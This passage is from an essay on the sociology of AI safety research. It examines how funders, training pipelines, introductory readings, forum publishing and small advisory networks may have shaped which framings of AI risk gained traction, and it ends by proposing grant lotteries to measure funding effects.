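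This kind of growth can preserve a framing's early lead even when the arguments for it are no stronger. Suppose 90 researchers work on one framing and 10 on another that is just as good, and each trains one student in their own approach. The field now has 180 people on the first framing and 20 on the second. The proportions haven't changed, but the gap has doubled from 80 to 160, and a newcomer looking for a supervisor will find nine times as many working on the first framing.

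Funders also help decide which questions become research programmes. One person can write a post about oracles in a weekend, but testing a claim about groups of agents takes engineers, computers and several months. Oracle research depended on Armstrong, whereas the group working on gradual disempowerment can continue if one member loses interest. Research on many-agent risks has also gained a specialist funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of three AI safety priorities for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give $100 million in 2026.

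The people who choose introductory readings may also influence which framings gain traction. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes how a newcomer in Finland learned about the subject through a local effective altruism group, online reading, a virtual conference and an introductory course run from Cambridge. A student who meets the agent picture in the first week of such a course will probably treat later material as a variation on it or an objection to it. Some courses include Christiano's stories, an advantage that Drexler's report can't easily match because of its length.

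This advantage comes partly from the writing, because course designers want short, clear texts. It also makes early popularity hard to reverse. A post that teachers choose for its brevity becomes the one almost everyone has read, and later writers have to refer to it.

### Forums in place of journals

The community publishes many of its arguments informally. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 research preprints, along with 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a more technical site closely linked to LessWrong. They grouped the material by topic and found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum. Two of their five groups were "agent alignment" and "tool alignment", so tools were again a recognisable research topic six years after Karnofsky had explained why he gave up on them. No funder had taken up his proposal, so the most likely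 reason is that GPT-3 had come out in the meantime.

Forums and institutions were never entirely separate. Sandberg recalls that the Future of Humanity Institute helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong grew out of that blog. LessWrong gives more voting power to users whose writing has scored well, so established members have the most say in what others notice. This could favour familiar ideas, but I know of no study that measures whether it does.

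A writer's standing does not seem to be enough to earn a high score. Armstrong was a well-known forum member with a position at Oxford, yet his 2011 defence of oracles scored far lower than "Simulators", which was published under a pseudonym.

Informal publication makes correction quick. Ngo's partial retraction on the services model took days, and would have taken months in a journal. But corrections to a forum post come mostly from people who already read the forum. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that its readers should rely less on blogs and more on academic publishing, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad on the scrutiny journals provide. An economist reviewing Critch's Production Web for a journal would probably have asked for evidence that companies adopt every efficient change. A forum reviewer did eventually raise this point.

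Journals can narrow research too. Sandberg writes that the Future of Humanity Institute's early staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The EU funded its first major project, which was about human enhancement. If the institute had depended entirely on academic grants, it would probably have produced less of its strange work on AI, which included both *Superintelligence* and the report that challenged it.

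### Did shared money narrow the range of views?

Critics think the same people have too much influence over which ideas survive. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview about the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper, the editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more mildly that researchers who built institutions outside universities escaped academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

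The MIRI review shows how small the field was. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had co-written one of the institute's reports. Of the four advisers, Dario Amodei had joined Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn in 2011, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy disclosed Christiano's collaboration and asked for newer papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that in 2015 Amodei had also helped to review applications for that institute's first round of AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find reviewers who understood the subject and knew nobody involved.

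A small circle can still be costly for unusual ideas. Suppose a good but odd proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. If its author can apply to five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If all five funders rely on the same advisers and always agree, the chance of getting funded is still 30%. Their agreement also protects the field from bad proposals, which would otherwise need to fool only one of the five. But an early framing is often vague and hard to tell from a bad idea, so a field that wants new framings benefits more from funders who disagree.

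The definition of the field can exclude ideas before any funder sees them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and organisations talk about their field in ways that conflict with the simple view that AI safety is any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. If funders of "AI safety" understand the term more narrowly than this, a sociologist studying how a welfare office uses AI may never apply, even though the work bears directly on how people lose influence over the state.

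Defenders can point to recorded changes of mind. Karnofsky publicly reversed his position. Most respondents to the 2021 survey had become less worried about a single superintelligence, and a community that only repeated its founding text would not report such a shift. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that safety researchers' work would not be enough, and a leading conference published it.

These examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody could disagree, but weaker evidence against the claim that the range of views was narrow. Karnofsky moved towards the community's view, partly because he had come to trust its members. The survey respondents moved between accounts of catastrophe. The survey had no question about people who had decided the whole subject was overblown and left, and those people would not have been on the mailing list. Insiders share some of this concern. The mistakes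 that interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* mentioned included insularity and too little independent thought.

No study compares similar framings that did and did not receive support, so nobody can say how much difference the support made. Funders choose ideas that already look promising, so their support looks influential even when those ideas would have succeeded without it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications on AI safety have grown increasingly fast since 2016. Open Philanthropy was expanding its grants then, but deep learning was also spreading through the industry, so the timing doesn't show how much funding contributed. A framing that faded because nobody would pay its author to write it up may have left no record.

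Funders could produce better evidence by awarding some grants by lottery. A grantmaker with 200 applications might fund the best 60, reject the worst 100 and draw lots among the other 40, then check after five years which projects had led to further research or changed anyone's mind. This would measure what a grant does for a project but provide less evidence about framings, because fewer than a dozen have attracted serious attention since 2011 and a funder can't draw lots among those.
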